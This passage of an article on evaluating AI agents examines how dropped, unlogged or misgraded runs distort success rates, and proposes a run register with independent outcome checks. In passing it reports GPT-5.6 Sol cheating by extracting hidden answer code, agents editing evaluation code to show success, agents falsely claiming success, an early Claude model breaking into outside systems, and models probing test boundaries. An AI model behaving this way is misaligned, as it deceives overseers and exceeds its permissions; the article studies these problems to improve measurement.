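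Reading code shows what a program can drop, but not how often it does. Maintainers may also have changed the code since April. Masters and colleagues chose the repositories by category, so the counts don't estimate how common each fault is among all agent software. They recommend that researchers publish a "drops manifest" with each score, listing what the score leaves out.

### Tasks and users that never reach the log

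Counting the runs that were started can't reveal failures that keep people from starting one. If the invoice agent keeps getting foreign-currency invoices wrong, the staff will stop giving it those, and its success rate will rise even though the agent hasn't improved. The company can detect this by comparing how many invoices of each kind arrived with how many went to the agent.

Tests built from past use miss the same failures that the records miss. The blog post *Your Eval Set Only Has Problems You Already Solved* argues that the usual sources of test cases all favor users who stayed. Records of past use contain many requests from each satisfied user but only one from a user who got a useless answer and left. Support tickets come only from people with the time and inclination to complain. Invented test cases cover only failures that the testers can imagine. A test score may therefore rise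 because the agent improved or because the users it served badly have left.

The post suggests counting the sessions that end after one message for each type of request, and comparing users' return rates by the type of their first request. It also recommends drawing extra test cases from slow or low-confidence responses, since retries are often behind long delays. Once a quarter, someone should read the first requests of twenty users who never came back and grade the answers.

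The post offers no data for its argument, and the signs it recommends are ambiguous. Someone who asks one question and leaves may have got what they needed. A low return rate for one type of request is a reason to read the answers to those requests, which is the step most likely to show whether they failed.

Task choice can also make agents look worse. In *Embodied First Exam*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on controlling simulated robots and reported results for 456 hard tasks out of 1,156. They had removed tasks they judged easy and tasks that a screening agent, GPT-6 Luna, had solved, so the success rates are lower than they would be on the full set. They warn that the screening may disadvantage GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent they tested, because it belongs to the same model family as GPT-6 Luna.

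### Exclusions in published datasets

Researchers who publish runs usually explain what they left out, which makes their datasets easier to audit than a company's log. Zhao and colleagues set aside 1,197 runs that broke off, which left 3,843. About 71% of their data came from runs that others had published, and they accepted those runs only if they were complete.

To compare all 21 combinations of model and agent software on the same tasks, they next kept only the 89 tasks for which they had a full set of runs. This larger cut removed the other 151 tasks and more than 2,000 completed runs. The 89 tasks should have given 1,869 runs, but 75 were unavailable because of failed executions, which left the 1,794 they analyzed.

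Only 4% of runs are missing from the 89 tasks that the researchers kept, compared with more than a third from the other 151. Some difference is inevitable, since they selected the most complete tasks. But if every run had independently had the overall 24% chance of breaking off, we would expect fewer than one of the 240 tasks to have all 21 runs, and at least 14 did. The interruptions must therefore have clustered on particular tasks. Tasks whose software environment won't start would produce this pattern, as would tasks that lead agents to exhaust the machine's memory. Leaving out runs where the environment didn't start does no harm, but leaving out runs where the agent exhausted the memory removes genuine failures.

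It is reasonable to exclude runs that failed because of genuine infrastructure faults. If a provider's servers go down for an hour, the runs lost in that hour are not evidence about the agent. Counting them as failures would make the result depend on the day of the test, and another laboratory couldn't reproduce it. Zhao and colleagues attribute the broken-off runs mainly to the infrastructure and the test software. They also had another reason to exclude them, because they wanted to find the step at which each run went wrong, and an incomplete record may not show it.

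The exclusion is sound if the cause lies outside the agent and is as likely to affect good runs as bad ones. Researchers can check this by comparing fault rates across agents and tasks on the same machines, and by rerunning some of the excluded runs. If the faults recur on the same tasks with one agent but not with another, the agent is probably causing them.

In Wang and colleagues' study, eight agents failed in 5,272 of 6,779 labeled attempts. The researchers left out 500 of these failures when they studied where attempts go wrong, but counted them in the success rates. In 422 of the 500, the agent never submitted an answer, so there was no trajectory, or record of the robot's movements, to examine. The model provider's content filter stopped the session in 161, including 83 of those 422. The researchers regard the other 339 attempts without a trajectory as the agents' own failures.

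The filter cases are harder to classify. Gemini 4 Argon accounts for 153 of the 161, partly because its agent software closes the session when the filter blocks a reply. Codex instead repeats the request, and Claude Code prompts the model to continue. A blocked session is weak evidence about the model's skill with robots, but the user still gets no result, so it is reasonable to count it as a failure when evaluating whether the whole product works.

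Removing *m* failures from *n* runs multiplies the success rate by n/(n − m). The effect would have been large here for one agent. The table uses the tests in which agents had full access to the simulator, and its last column shows the rates if Wang and colleagues had dropped the excluded failures there too:

| Agent | Tests solved out of 391 | Excluded failures | Reported success rate | Rate without the excluded failures |
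|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 303 | 1 | 77.5% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 232 | 2 | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 167 | 163 | 42.7% | 73.2% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 147 | 49 | 37.6% | 43.0% |

Gemini 4 Argon would move from about 17 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 to about 14 points ahead of it.

### When the dropping rule decides the result

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, met an extreme case of this problem when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. One of its measures is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of agent software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in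 three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

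Discarding runs in which the model cheated overstates its ability if it cheated on tasks that it couldn't solve honestly, because this removes failures. If it also cheated on tasks that it could have solved, counting every such run as a failure makes it look weaker than it is. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems.

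Masters and colleagues measured the effect of reporting rules on several benchmarks by regrading published outputs. The largest change was 20.9 percentage points, on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. The same submissions had a pass rate of 34.2% when passing meant finishing above the median and 13.3% when it meant winning a gold medal. No runs dropped out, so the change came from redefining success. On tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, switching between grading the final database and grading the agent's actions changed scores by up to 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

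Their example of a dropping rule has a smaller effect. With the same version of GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, Agentless scores 15.6 points higher than SWE-agent if a missing patch counts as a failure and 13.3 points higher if the task is left out. SWE-agent submitted nothing for 50 of the 500 tasks and Agentless for only 4, so leaving out those tasks raises SWE-agent's rate by a ninth and Agentless's by less than a hundredth. On HumanEval and GPQA, which ask for a single piece of code or a single answer, alternative rules changed the scores by a point or less.

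An auditor who has the raw runs can repeat this check on any comparison, once counting blanks as failures and once leaving them out. Agentless leads under both rules, though the size of its lead changes.

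## How the moment of recording changes a success rate

Coding agents leave public records on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and two of the best-known agents have started those records at different moments. Changes to a project usually arrive as pull requests, which are proposals to add a set of changes, each with a page for discussion. The author can open a pull request as a draft, which signals that the work is unfinished, and mark it ready for review later. A maintainer can merge the pull request, which makes the changes part of the project, or somebody can close it without merging, which leaves them out.

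According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025), GitHub's Copilot agent used to open a draft pull request as soon as it started work. A run that went wrong therefore left a public page, even if the agent never changed a line. OpenAI's Codex works in a separate environment and shows its result to the user first. The user can then request revisions, open a pull request, or copy the changes to their own machine, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex*. If the user gives up, nothing appears on GitHub, because a run is recorded there only after a person approves the result.

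This difference makes Codex look more successful than it is, as lukehoban pointed out in HiPHInch's discussion *Tracking Copilot vs. Codex vs. Cursor vs. Devin PR Performance*. He works on coding agents at GitHub, so he has an interest in explaining Copilot's lower figures. But frognumber, a Codex user, said much the same there, reporting that they don't make a pull request when Codex produces nonsense.

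### The merge rates of Codex and Copilot

Logicstar's *Agents in the Wild*, a dashboard of public pull requests, calculates a merge rate for each agent by dividing merged pull requests by all closed ones, merged or not. An undated snapshot of the dashboard, covering pull requests created since 15 May 2025, gives these figures:

| Agent | Opened | Closed | Merged | Merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
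| OpenAI Codex | 2,079,554 | 1,928,476 | 1,800,742 | 93.38% |
| GitHub Copilot | 320,077 | 258,260 | 199,988 | 77.44% |

Human programmers had a merge rate of 80.34% on the same dashboard, well below Codex's and slightly above Copilot's. The dashboard's makers advise great caution in using merge rates to judge agents, because Copilot opens drafts without prior approval, while Codex needs a person's approval first.

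Willison (2025), in *aavetis/PRarena*, searched GitHub at the start of October 2025 and found 1.9 million pull requests for Codex and 247,000 for Copilot. The snapshot's totals are only a little higher, so it probably dates from autumn 2025. Willison's merge rates are lower, at 84.2% for Codex and 61.5% for Copilot, because he divided by all pull requests, including those still open.

Open pull requests are censored, because their outcomes aren't known yet. On the dashboard, 19% of Copilot's were still open, compared with 7% of Codex's. Logicstar leaves them out because they are either under review or forgotten, so a draft that a user abandons without closing doesn't count against the agent, even though it is a failure with a public page. Leaving them out can't explain why Codex's success rate is higher, though. If every open Copilot pull request were merged and every open Codex one were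 rejected, Copilot's rate would be 81.8% and Codex's would still be 86.6%.

### How many abandoned runs would close the gap

If Codex were exactly as good as Copilot, and the whole gap in their merge rates came from Codex runs that users abandoned in private, Codex's true success rate would be Copilot's 77.44%. Its 1,800,742 merged pull requests would then come from about 2,325,000 attempts. Only 1,928,476 of those attempts appear as closed pull requests, so about 397,000 runs, or 17% of the total, would be unrecorded.

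That is roughly one abandoned run for every five closed pull requests. Codex would have failed about 525,000 times, and the public record would contain 128,000 of those failures, or 24%. In the formula for the recorded success rate, a/b would be about 4.

The 397,000 figure depends on assuming that the agents are equally good, which a comparison is supposed to test, so it is not an estimate of how many Codex runs people abandoned. The calculation also assumes that every successful Codex run became a pull request, but some users copy good results to their own machines. For every 100,000 successes missing for this reason, closing the gap would take another 29,000 abandoned runs.

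The two agents are also used in different kinds of repositories. Logicstar found that people use Codex mainly in repositories with ten stars (public bookmarks) or fewer, and that agents' merge rates drop in popular repositories. Someone working alone on a hobby project can merge a pull request without asking anyone, while a popular project may have several reviewers. *Dashboard tracking all GitHub PRs and analyzing Code Agent activity* (mnmueller, 2025) puts agents' share of all pull requests at about 7%, but only 1–2% in popular repositories.

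Merge rates can differ considerably between repositories even when the agent and the recording trigger are the same. Between May 2025 and March 2026, Microsoft's .NET team used Copilot's agent in seven of the repositories it maintains, with merge rates ranging from 64.8% to 79.7%. That 15-point spread is almost as large as the 16-point gap between Codex and Copilot on the dashboard. In the largest of these projects, dotnet/runtime, the rate rose from 42% in the first month to about 71% in early 2026. Microsoft attributes this rise to people learning which tasks to assign, how to write instructions and how to work with the agent.

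Comparing the agents only in popular repositories removes some of these differences. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers closed pull requests that had at least one human comment and came from repositories with at least 500 stars. Of these, 2,834 of Codex's 3,989 were merged (71%), compared with 839 of Copilot's 1,429 (59%). Both rates are much lower than on the dashboard, but Codex still leads. Adding about 840 unrecorded failed runs would lower Codex's rate to Copilot's, and these runs would again make up 17% of the enlarged total. This match doesn't confirm the first calculation, because both assume that the agents are equally good.

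### Counting only pull requests marked ready

PRarena, a tracker run by Albert Avetisian, deals with early drafts by calculating two success rates for each agent. In the chart that Willison reproduces, one rate covers all pull requests and the other covers only those marked ready. A draft that its user abandons before marking it ready lowers only the first rate.

Suppose two equally good agents each start 100 jobs. Users abandon 25 of each agent's jobs and approve the results of the other 75. Maintainers then merge 60 of those results and reject 15.

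| | Agent that opens a draft at the start | Agent that opens a pull request after approval |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs started | 100 | 100 |
| Public pull requests | 100 | 75 |
| Merge rate, all pull requests | 60% | 80% |
| Pull requests marked ready | 75 | 75 |
| Merge rate, ready pull requests | 80% | 80% |

Counting only ready pull requests gives both agents a success rate of 80%. This compares them correctly but overstates how often they succeed, since each succeeded in only 60 of its 100 jobs. The filter removes 25 failures from the first agent's record and can't add the 25 missing from the second's. The ready rate is therefore enough for choosing between the agents, but deciding whether either is good enough for a job requires the 60% rate.

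Even this comparison is fair only if users are equally strict with both agents. If they mark the other agent's drafts ready after a quick look but test Codex's code before opening a pull request, the ready rate will still favor Codex.

In dotnet/runtime, 59 of Copilot's 878 pull requests contain no changed lines. Microsoft says the developer had typically changed their mind before the agent began coding, or the agent had made no changes because the issue was already fixed. Fifty-six of these pull requests are closed, and none was merged. Excluding them would raise the merge rate from 67.9% to 73.1%. If Copilot had waited for approval as Codex does, instead of opening a draft early, most of these runs would probably have left no public record.

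Copilot has since moved partway towards Codex's arrangement. At the end of March, GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced that the agent could work without opening a pull request. This is now the default for sessions on GitHub's website, according to GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent*. The user reviews the changes and clicks a button to create the pull request, or asks for one in the original prompt. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* lists integrations that still open a pull request directly, including those for Azure Boards, Jira and Linear.

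Two different events can therefore now add a Copilot run to the public record. Copilot's merge rate will probably rise as more users discard bad results in private, whether or not the agent gets better. Anyone plotting the rate over time should mark a break at the start of April 2026. Microsoft's figures end on 22 March, just before the change.

### Why pull requests go unmerged

A closed pull request isn't always a failure by the agent. In one Microsoft example, a developer asked Copilot to make .NET reject certain unusual search patterns. The agent made the change cleanly but had to alter existing tests, and those tests showed that the old behavior was deliberate. The developer closed the pull request and the original issue, and estimated that the agent had saved him several hours of investigation.

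Peralta and colleagues tried to measure how often this sort of thing happens. They read 353 rejected pull requests from popular repositories, with two people classifying each one independently:

| Reason for rejection | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clear agent failure, such as failing tests or a reviewer saying the change didn't work | 126 | 35.7% |
| Workflow, such as a duplicate, inactivity or a pull request opened as a test | 110 | 31.2% |
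| No visible reason | 117 | 33.1% |

They conclude that rejections substantially overstate agent error. The size of the overstatement depends on how many of the unexplained rejections in the third row were the agent's fault. Agents caused 36% of rejections if none of these were their fault, and 69% if all were. Maintainers rejected 37% of the pull requests in the wider dataset, so agent failures would account for about 13% to 25% of all pull requests in it.

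The unexplained share can be much larger. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), another study of several coding agents, reports that 67.9% of rejected pull requests had no clear feedback. Peralta and colleagues had excluded pull requests that no person commented on, which probably explains part of the difference.

How a study defines agent failure matters as much as missing explanations. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) puts only 13 of 600 rejected pull requests, or 2%, in its "agentic" category, which covers problems such as ignoring a reviewer's instructions. It puts another 99 that failed automated checks or tests in a different category. Peralta and colleagues count failing tests as agent failures, so the 2% and their 36% don't measure the same thing.

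Some rejections come from the service around the model. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found 23 in which the agent was unreachable, produced erroneous output or failed while running. This group also includes pull requests with no commits (saved sets of changes). In one case, Copilot had hit a limit on the number of requests it could make. Other pull requests close because another pull request fixed the problem first, which *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) lists among its 12 reasons. If a developer gives one bug to three agents and merges the best result, the other two pull requests may close unmerged even if both would have worked.

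Merging is an imperfect sign of success too. Peralta and colleagues also read 364 merged pull requests and found that reviewers had helped with 15.4% of them, half the time through feedback that the agent acted on and half the time by adding their own commits. This help was visible in 29 of Copilot's 49 merged pull requests but only 1 of Codex's 167. Peralta and colleagues link such differences to the repositories' review practices. The differences could also come from when recording begins, because a Codex user can ask for revisions before the pull request exists, while Copilot's revisions happened on a public page.

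### Coding sessions recorded at commit

The same problem affects research on how much agent-written code people keep. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on public projects. The share of agent-written code that reached a commit rose from 44.3% in the first release, in April 2026, to 59.4% in the September release. Between those releases, the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707 and the share of sessions using Anthropic's Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%, so the increase doesn't show that agents improved.

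The sessions come from developers who chose to install a logging tool called Entire. According to Entire's *Overview*, the tool captures a session while the developer works, but saves it as a lasting record when the developer or the agent makes a commit. The record goes online the next time the developer uploads code. An earlier version used the same trigger by default but also had an option to save a record after each agent response, which would catch work the developer later abandoned.

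Because a commit triggers the recording, a session is missing from the dataset if the developer throws away everything the agent wrote and commits nothing. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this and say that it probably makes agents look more successful and efficient than they are. Some bad sessions are still recorded, because developers may commit something anyway. In the 50 lowest-rated sessions, users commonly interrupted and ended the session before the agent delivered anything meaningful.

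The researchers also calculate how much the missing sessions could change the results. A language model rated each recorded session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. If abandoned sessions made up 10% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9. At 20% it would be 58.6, and at 30% it would be 51.2. Similarly, if a fifth of all the code the agents wrote was in sessions that never reached a commit, the share of code that people kept would be about 48% instead of 59.4%.

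The 59.4% figure also leaves out sessions in which people wrote all the committed code, a quarter of the dataset. In many of these, the agent may only have answered questions or run commands. But if it wrote code and the developer discarded all of it before committing their own, the exclusion removes a session in which none of the agent's code survived. The excluded sessions are at least in the published data, so another researcher could include them in the calculation.

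## Logging every run from launch, including abandoned ones

Codex runs appear on GitHub, and coding sessions appear in SWE-chat, only after something has gone well. A run register avoids this condition because the software lists every run at launch, before anyone can know how it will end. Each entry stays open until something closes it with a final state. An entry is a few lines long. The full log of everything the agent read, wrote and did is a separate file, which a company may keep for only some runs.

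### Opening the entry

The program that launches the agent should write the entry first, wait for the register to confirm the save, and then start the agent. If the agent starts first, a crash in the first second leaves no record. The register should also be on a different machine. In the invoice example, run 10 used up all the memory on its machine, and a register there might have crashed too.

If the launcher writes an entry and the agent then fails to start, the entry should stay, because somebody asked for the work and didn't get it. If the register is unreachable, the safest rule is to start no runs until it is back. A company that can't accept the interruption can save entries to a local file and copy them to the register later, though it may lose some if the machine fails.

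The launcher can't log runs that people start another way. Developers often run agents from a command line while testing, and some of that testing turns into real work. One remedy is to give only the launcher the password for the model provider's service, so that an agent started any other way can't call the model.

The launcher should also store the success condition, the test that will decide whether the run worked. For an invoice run, the condition might be that the total matches the supplier's statement and every invoice in the folder appears exactly once. An accountant who sets the standard after seeing the result may decide that a reconciliation with one missing invoice is close enough. She can't make the same allowance for a run that crashed, so a standard set afterwards tends to favor runs that delivered something. If the condition turns out to be badly written, the company can rewrite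 it and apply the new version to all the old runs, including those that failed the first.

### Two sample entries

These are the entries for two of Monday's runs, run 8, which a clerk stopped after forty minutes, and run 10, which crashed:

| When written | Field | Run 8 | Run 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Task | Supplier 114, September | Supplier 207, September |
| Launch | Earlier run of this task | none | none |
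| Launch | Start | Monday 13:10 | Monday 15:02 |
| Launch | Started by | accounts clerk | accounts clerk |
| Launch | Agent and model versions | 2.3; model of 1 September | 2.3; model of 1 September |
| Launch | Limits | 100 steps, 2 hours | 100 steps, 2 hours |
| Launch | Network access, as tested | file server only | file server only |
| Launch | Success condition | version 4 | version 4 |
| Launch | Full log kept | no | yes |
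| During the run | Last sign of life | 13:50, step 71 | 15:19, step 38 |
| Closing | Closed by | agent software, 13:50 | closing program, 15:25 |
| Closing | Final state | abandoned | crashed |
| Closing | Cause | user left | out of memory |
| Closing | Evidence | click on the stop button | server's error log |
| Closing | Agent's claim | none | none |
| Closing | Outcome check | no reconciliation found | no reconciliation found |

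Several of these fields help answer questions that arise only after a run. A commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, gives the example of a customer who paid for a security test of an AI system and learns three months later that the test environment was set up wrongly. The customer needs a dated record of each run to find out whether theirs were affected. The commentary lists, among other items, the version of the test software, the network access in effect, the permitted targets, the settings of the model and its safeguards, and an identifier for the stored evidence. Without such records, the customer may be unable to find out, because the logs may have expired or somebody may have changed a setting without noting which jobs used it.

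The network field should record whether the launcher could reach the internet, tested for example by trying to load an outside website. The intended setting is of little use, because runs where it failed would still be logged as "no internet access".

### Signs of life and final states

While the agent works, its software signals to the register every minute that it is still running and reports the number of steps taken. The step count matters because a program stuck in a loop can keep sending signals for hours.

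When the clerk clicks the stop button on run 8, the agent software is still working, so it writes the final state itself. Run 10 can't do that after its crash. A separate closing program on the register's machine checks every few minutes for open entries whose runs have stopped sending signals. At 15:25 it finds no signal from run 10 since 15:19. It then checks the server's error log, which shows that the operating system killed the process for lack of memory, and closes the entry as crashed. If the error log had been empty, it would have closed the run as unknown.

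How long the closing program should wait depends on how reliable the signals are. Suppose the network loses 1% of them at random. A 24-hour run sends 1,440 signals. If the program acts after two missed signals in a row, it has about a 13% chance of wrongly closing that run. If it waits for three, the chance is about 0.1%. Real outages tend to block many signals in a row, so waiting five or ten minutes is safer. When a run that looked dead starts signaling again, the software should add a correction to the entry and leave the first closing visible.

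Five final states cover most needs. A run is *delivered* if it returned a result, right or wrong. It has *failed* if the software caught an error and ended the run without a result, and *crashed* if the process died before it could close its log entry. It is *abandoned* if the agent, a person or a preset limit stopped it before it delivered. Anything else is *unknown*. An entry has no final state while its run is still in progress.

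The company needs both the final state, which records how a run ended, and the outcome check, which records what it achieved. Of Monday's ten runs, six are delivered, three are abandoned and one crashes, and the check shows that four of the six delivered results are correct.

Runs that didn't deliver are worth checking too. An agent that pays invoices might crash just after sending a payment, and a clerk who sees "crashed" and restarts it would pay twice. The success condition should specify whether such a run counts as a success.

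### When a run counts as abandoned

Two people who read the same run should give it the same label, and they are most likely to differ over "abandoned". *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists four ways a benchmark run stops: the agent decides to stop, or the run reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. In everyday use, a run can also stop because the user leaves, loses patience or starts again in another window.

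The labeler's first question should be whether the run handed over a result. If it did, it is delivered, even if the user had already gone home. If it didn't, and no error or crash ended it, the run is abandoned and its cause is the *first* event that stopped it:

| Cause | The first event that stopped the run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gave up | The agent ended the run without a result, or refused the task | Run 7, where a supplier's file would not open |
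| User left | A person stopped the run or closed the session, or didn't answer a necessary question within 24 hours | Run 8 |
| Replaced | A person or program stopped the run because another run of the same task had already started | A clerk opens a second window, starts again, then stops the first run |
| Budget ran out | The run reached its limit on time, steps, tokens or money | Run 9 |
| Monitor | A safety monitor halted the run | The agent tries to reach a forbidden website |

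The last cause is becoming more common. Anthropic now has monitors that halt evaluation and training runs when a model probes the boundary of its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

Some cases need to be decided in advance. A message that only explains why there is no reconciliation isn't a result, however helpful it is. A partial reconciliation is a result if it contains what the success condition tests, though the check will probably mark it wrong. If the clerk stops run 8 on Monday and starts a new one on Tuesday, the cause is that the user left, because the second run didn't exist when she stopped the first. If the agent ends the run early because it has few steps left, the cause is that it gave up.

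Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at UK AISI underestimated what models could do in a cybersecurity test because some models refused to take part. A hard refusal, in which the model ends the run abruptly, is easy to label, but a soft refusal, in which it stops engaging with the task, can be harder. If the model then idles until it reaches the step limit, the register will show that the budget ran out, and the refusal will be visible only in the full log.

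The agent also needs a command for giving up. In one cybersecurity test that Anthropic describes, an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not abort its task and went on to break into outside systems. That outcome is extreme, but an agent with no way to give up will at least use up the rest of its budget, and the log will show the wrong reason for the run ending.

A company can test its rules by having two people separately label the same 50 runs, including many abandoned ones, and then rewriting any rule the two applied differently. It shouldn't expect perfect agreement. Kirgis and colleagues looked for faulty tasks in a 50-task benchmark, and their judgments matched those of an earlier team at Amazon on 41 of the tasks.

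### Retries and missing entries

On Tuesday the clerk reruns the job from run 8 and it succeeds. The rerun gets its own entry as run 11, with the same task as run 8 and "run 8" in the field for earlier runs. The register now shows eleven runs on ten tasks, with five successes. The task field should hold something stable, such as the supplier's number and the month. If it held the clerk's instructions, rewording them would make the retry look like a new task, as it does in AgentEnsemble.

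Automatic retries need log entries too, as do helper agents that the main agent starts. A helper agent's entry should include the number of the run it belongs to, so that nobody counts it as a separate attempt at the task.

Once a week, someone should compare the register with a source that doesn't depend on it, such as the job scheduler or the provider's bill. The register and the scheduler's list should be matched job by job, because their totals can agree even when the register is wrong. If each lists 200 runs, the register may still omit three and list three others twice. The bill is more useful if every call to the model carries a run number, which a company can arrange by sending all calls through one program that adds it. A call without a number then points directly to a run that is missing from the register.

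### Limits, storage and privacy

Every entry in the register should include the run's time limit, because the limit partly determines how many runs are recorded as abandoned. If the company cuts its limit from two hours to one, some slow runs that would have succeeded will run out of time, and the success rate will fall even though the agent is the same. Kirgis and colleagues point out that when limits interrupt many runs, a small gain in efficiency can produce a large gain in accuracy. They also cite an analysis of cybersecurity tests in which performance kept rising with the number of tokens allowed, up to 50 million.

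Storage is rarely an obstacle to keeping the register. Suppose a company makes 10,000 runs a month, and that an entry takes 2 kilobytes and a full log 5 megabytes. The entries come to 20 megabytes a month and the full logs to 50 gigabytes. Many companies can afford to store even the full logs, but reading them can be expensive. Kirgis and colleagues discuss a common objection to log analysis, which is the expense of having a strong model read million-token logs several times. They reply that reading a few logs closely teaches more than paying for additional runs.

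A company that doesn't want to keep everything can keep an entry for every run and the full log for a known fraction of them. The launcher should pick those runs at random, at launch, and record the choice in each run's entry. If someone picks them after the runs end, they will be tempted to keep the ones that look interesting or complete, which would bias the sample again. At 5%, the company keeps about 500 full logs a month. If the agent opened the wrong supplier's file in 60 of them, it probably did so in about 12% of all runs, give or take 3 percentage points.

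Another option is to hold every full log until the run closes, then keep all the logs of runs that didn't deliver and a random 5% of those that did. This keeps more logs of failures, and because the fractions are known, a reader can correct for them by counting each log of a delivered run as twenty. But silent failures are among the delivered runs, so the company will still lose 95% of their logs.

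Kirgis and colleagues divide the full log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent received before it acted, including instructions that the agent software or the model provider adds without showing the user. The execution covers each model reply, command, error message and change in the environment. The outputs include the final answer and the grading, with the rule the grader used and the material it was given.

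Full logs can contain invoices, customers' messages and passwords. The short entry needs none of this, and can give a job title instead of a name and a task number instead of the instructions. When a customer asks for their data to be deleted, the company can delete the full log but keep the entry so that the number of runs stays correct, adding a note of when and why it deleted the log. For outside reviewers, Kirgis and colleagues recommend a mixture of anonymizing the logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access. Managers should leave the "user left" label out of staff appraisals, or clerks will learn to let hopeless runs continue until the limit.

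### Why the outcome needs its own check

A register guarantees that every run has an entry, but it doesn't show whether an agent's claim of success is true. In some settings, nearly all failures are runs that the agent wrongly reported as successes.

In 2026 one developer tested a browser agent, which reads web pages and clicks and types on them. The test used four tasks and two models, with twenty runs of each combination, for 160 runs in total. After each run, a program checked the page against a success condition that the developer had set beforehand and never shown to the agent. For the login task, the page had to show a "Logout" link in place of "Login". The program also stored the agent's own claim about the result, but used the check when the two disagreed.

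The developer published the number of silent failures for each combination. The successes below follow by subtraction:

| Task | Mistral Small: silent failures | Mistral Small: successes | gpt-oss-120b: silent failures | gpt-oss-120b: successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Element count | 18 | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Dynamic controls | 20 | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Delete to one | 12 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
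| Total | 50 | 25 | 41 | 39 |

The other five runs, all by Mistral Small on the deletion task, reached the step limit without a conclusion. So 96 of the 160 runs failed, and the agent reported success in 91 of them and failure in none.

If only runs that ended in a reported success were logged, the log would hold 155 runs and no failures, and both models would have perfect records. Registering every run at launch without checking outcomes would add the five runs that hit the limit, giving 155 delivered runs out of 160 (97%). With an outcome check, the number of successes falls to 64 out of 160 (40%). By that check, gpt-oss-120b succeeded in 49% of its runs and Mistral Small in 31%, although which model did better depended on the task.

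In an earlier part of the experiment, an agent using the model Llama-3.3-70B made a false report without any error message. The agent logged in successfully and correctly noted that a "Logout" link meant the login had worked. Then it clicked the link, which logged it out, saw "Login" on the page, and reported that as the sign of success. The agent failed silently in 34 of 89 runs of this task, with rates ranging from 10% to 60% across sessions.

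The agents could report failure. In a separate test, the developer broke the session halfway through the login task by clearing the cookies and reloading the page. Mistral Small noticed that the login page was back and reported honestly in 18 of 20 runs. A log that relies on agents to report failure may therefore include obvious breakdowns but miss subtle ones.

The developer's own analysis had the same kind of fault. One script was supposed to test whether silent failures on the login task had a distinctive pattern, in which the agent reaches the goal before its last step and then undoes it. The script looked for the pattern only in runs already classed as silent failures, so it could only print 100%, which the developer had taken as confirmation. After the script was rewritten to label every run, the pattern appeared in all 17 silent failures examined and in none of 36 successes. The second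 figure is partly true by definition, because a successful run ends with the step that reaches the goal.

One person wrote the software, ran it, checked it and reported the results, and nobody has replicated the work. Eight combinations of task and model are weak evidence about agents in general, and a different choice of tasks could have produced far fewer silent failures. Part of the work can't be repeated because the provider has withdrawn the Llama model. The developer found five measurement errors, and caught two of them only because the software happened to record which element the agent clicked and how many steps it took, so it's worth logging easily recorded details before anyone has a use for them.

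The check should test the real state of the page, file or database, and it should run where the agent can't change it. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases in which agents altered the evaluation code so that it reported success.

### When the check itself is wrong

An independent check can still give wrong answers, and people find these errors by reading full logs. Kirgis and colleagues examined the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service benchmark tau-bench, using runs by 13 models. They started with tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. Two language models then read the full logs of failed runs, along with the airline's policy and the expected answer, and the researchers checked each task themselves.

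They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer broke the policy that the agent had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and another eight had faults in the database or the grading. In one task, for example, the grader rejected correct actions because of mismatched data types.

Their measure was pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of five attempts at a task. If an agent made *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeeded, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to pick five attempts from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to pick five from all *n*:

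C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

If an agent succeeds in eight of ten attempts at a task, the chance that five attempts drawn at random from those ten all succeed is 56/252, or 22%. The agent's score is the average of this chance over all tasks. The mean score of the 13 models was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones. Their mean on the 25 faulty tasks was therefore 1.6%, so half the benchmark was close to impossible to pass five times in a row.

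The corrected figure may be somewhat too high. The search began with failed runs, so it could find tasks where the grader rejected good work, but not tasks where it accepted bad work. Deciding which tasks were flawed also took judgment. The Amazon team had flagged 24 tasks, 20 of them among the same 25. GPT-5 flagged 35 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33. Each model flagged nearly all the tasks that the researchers had identified, plus about ten that the researchers considered sound.

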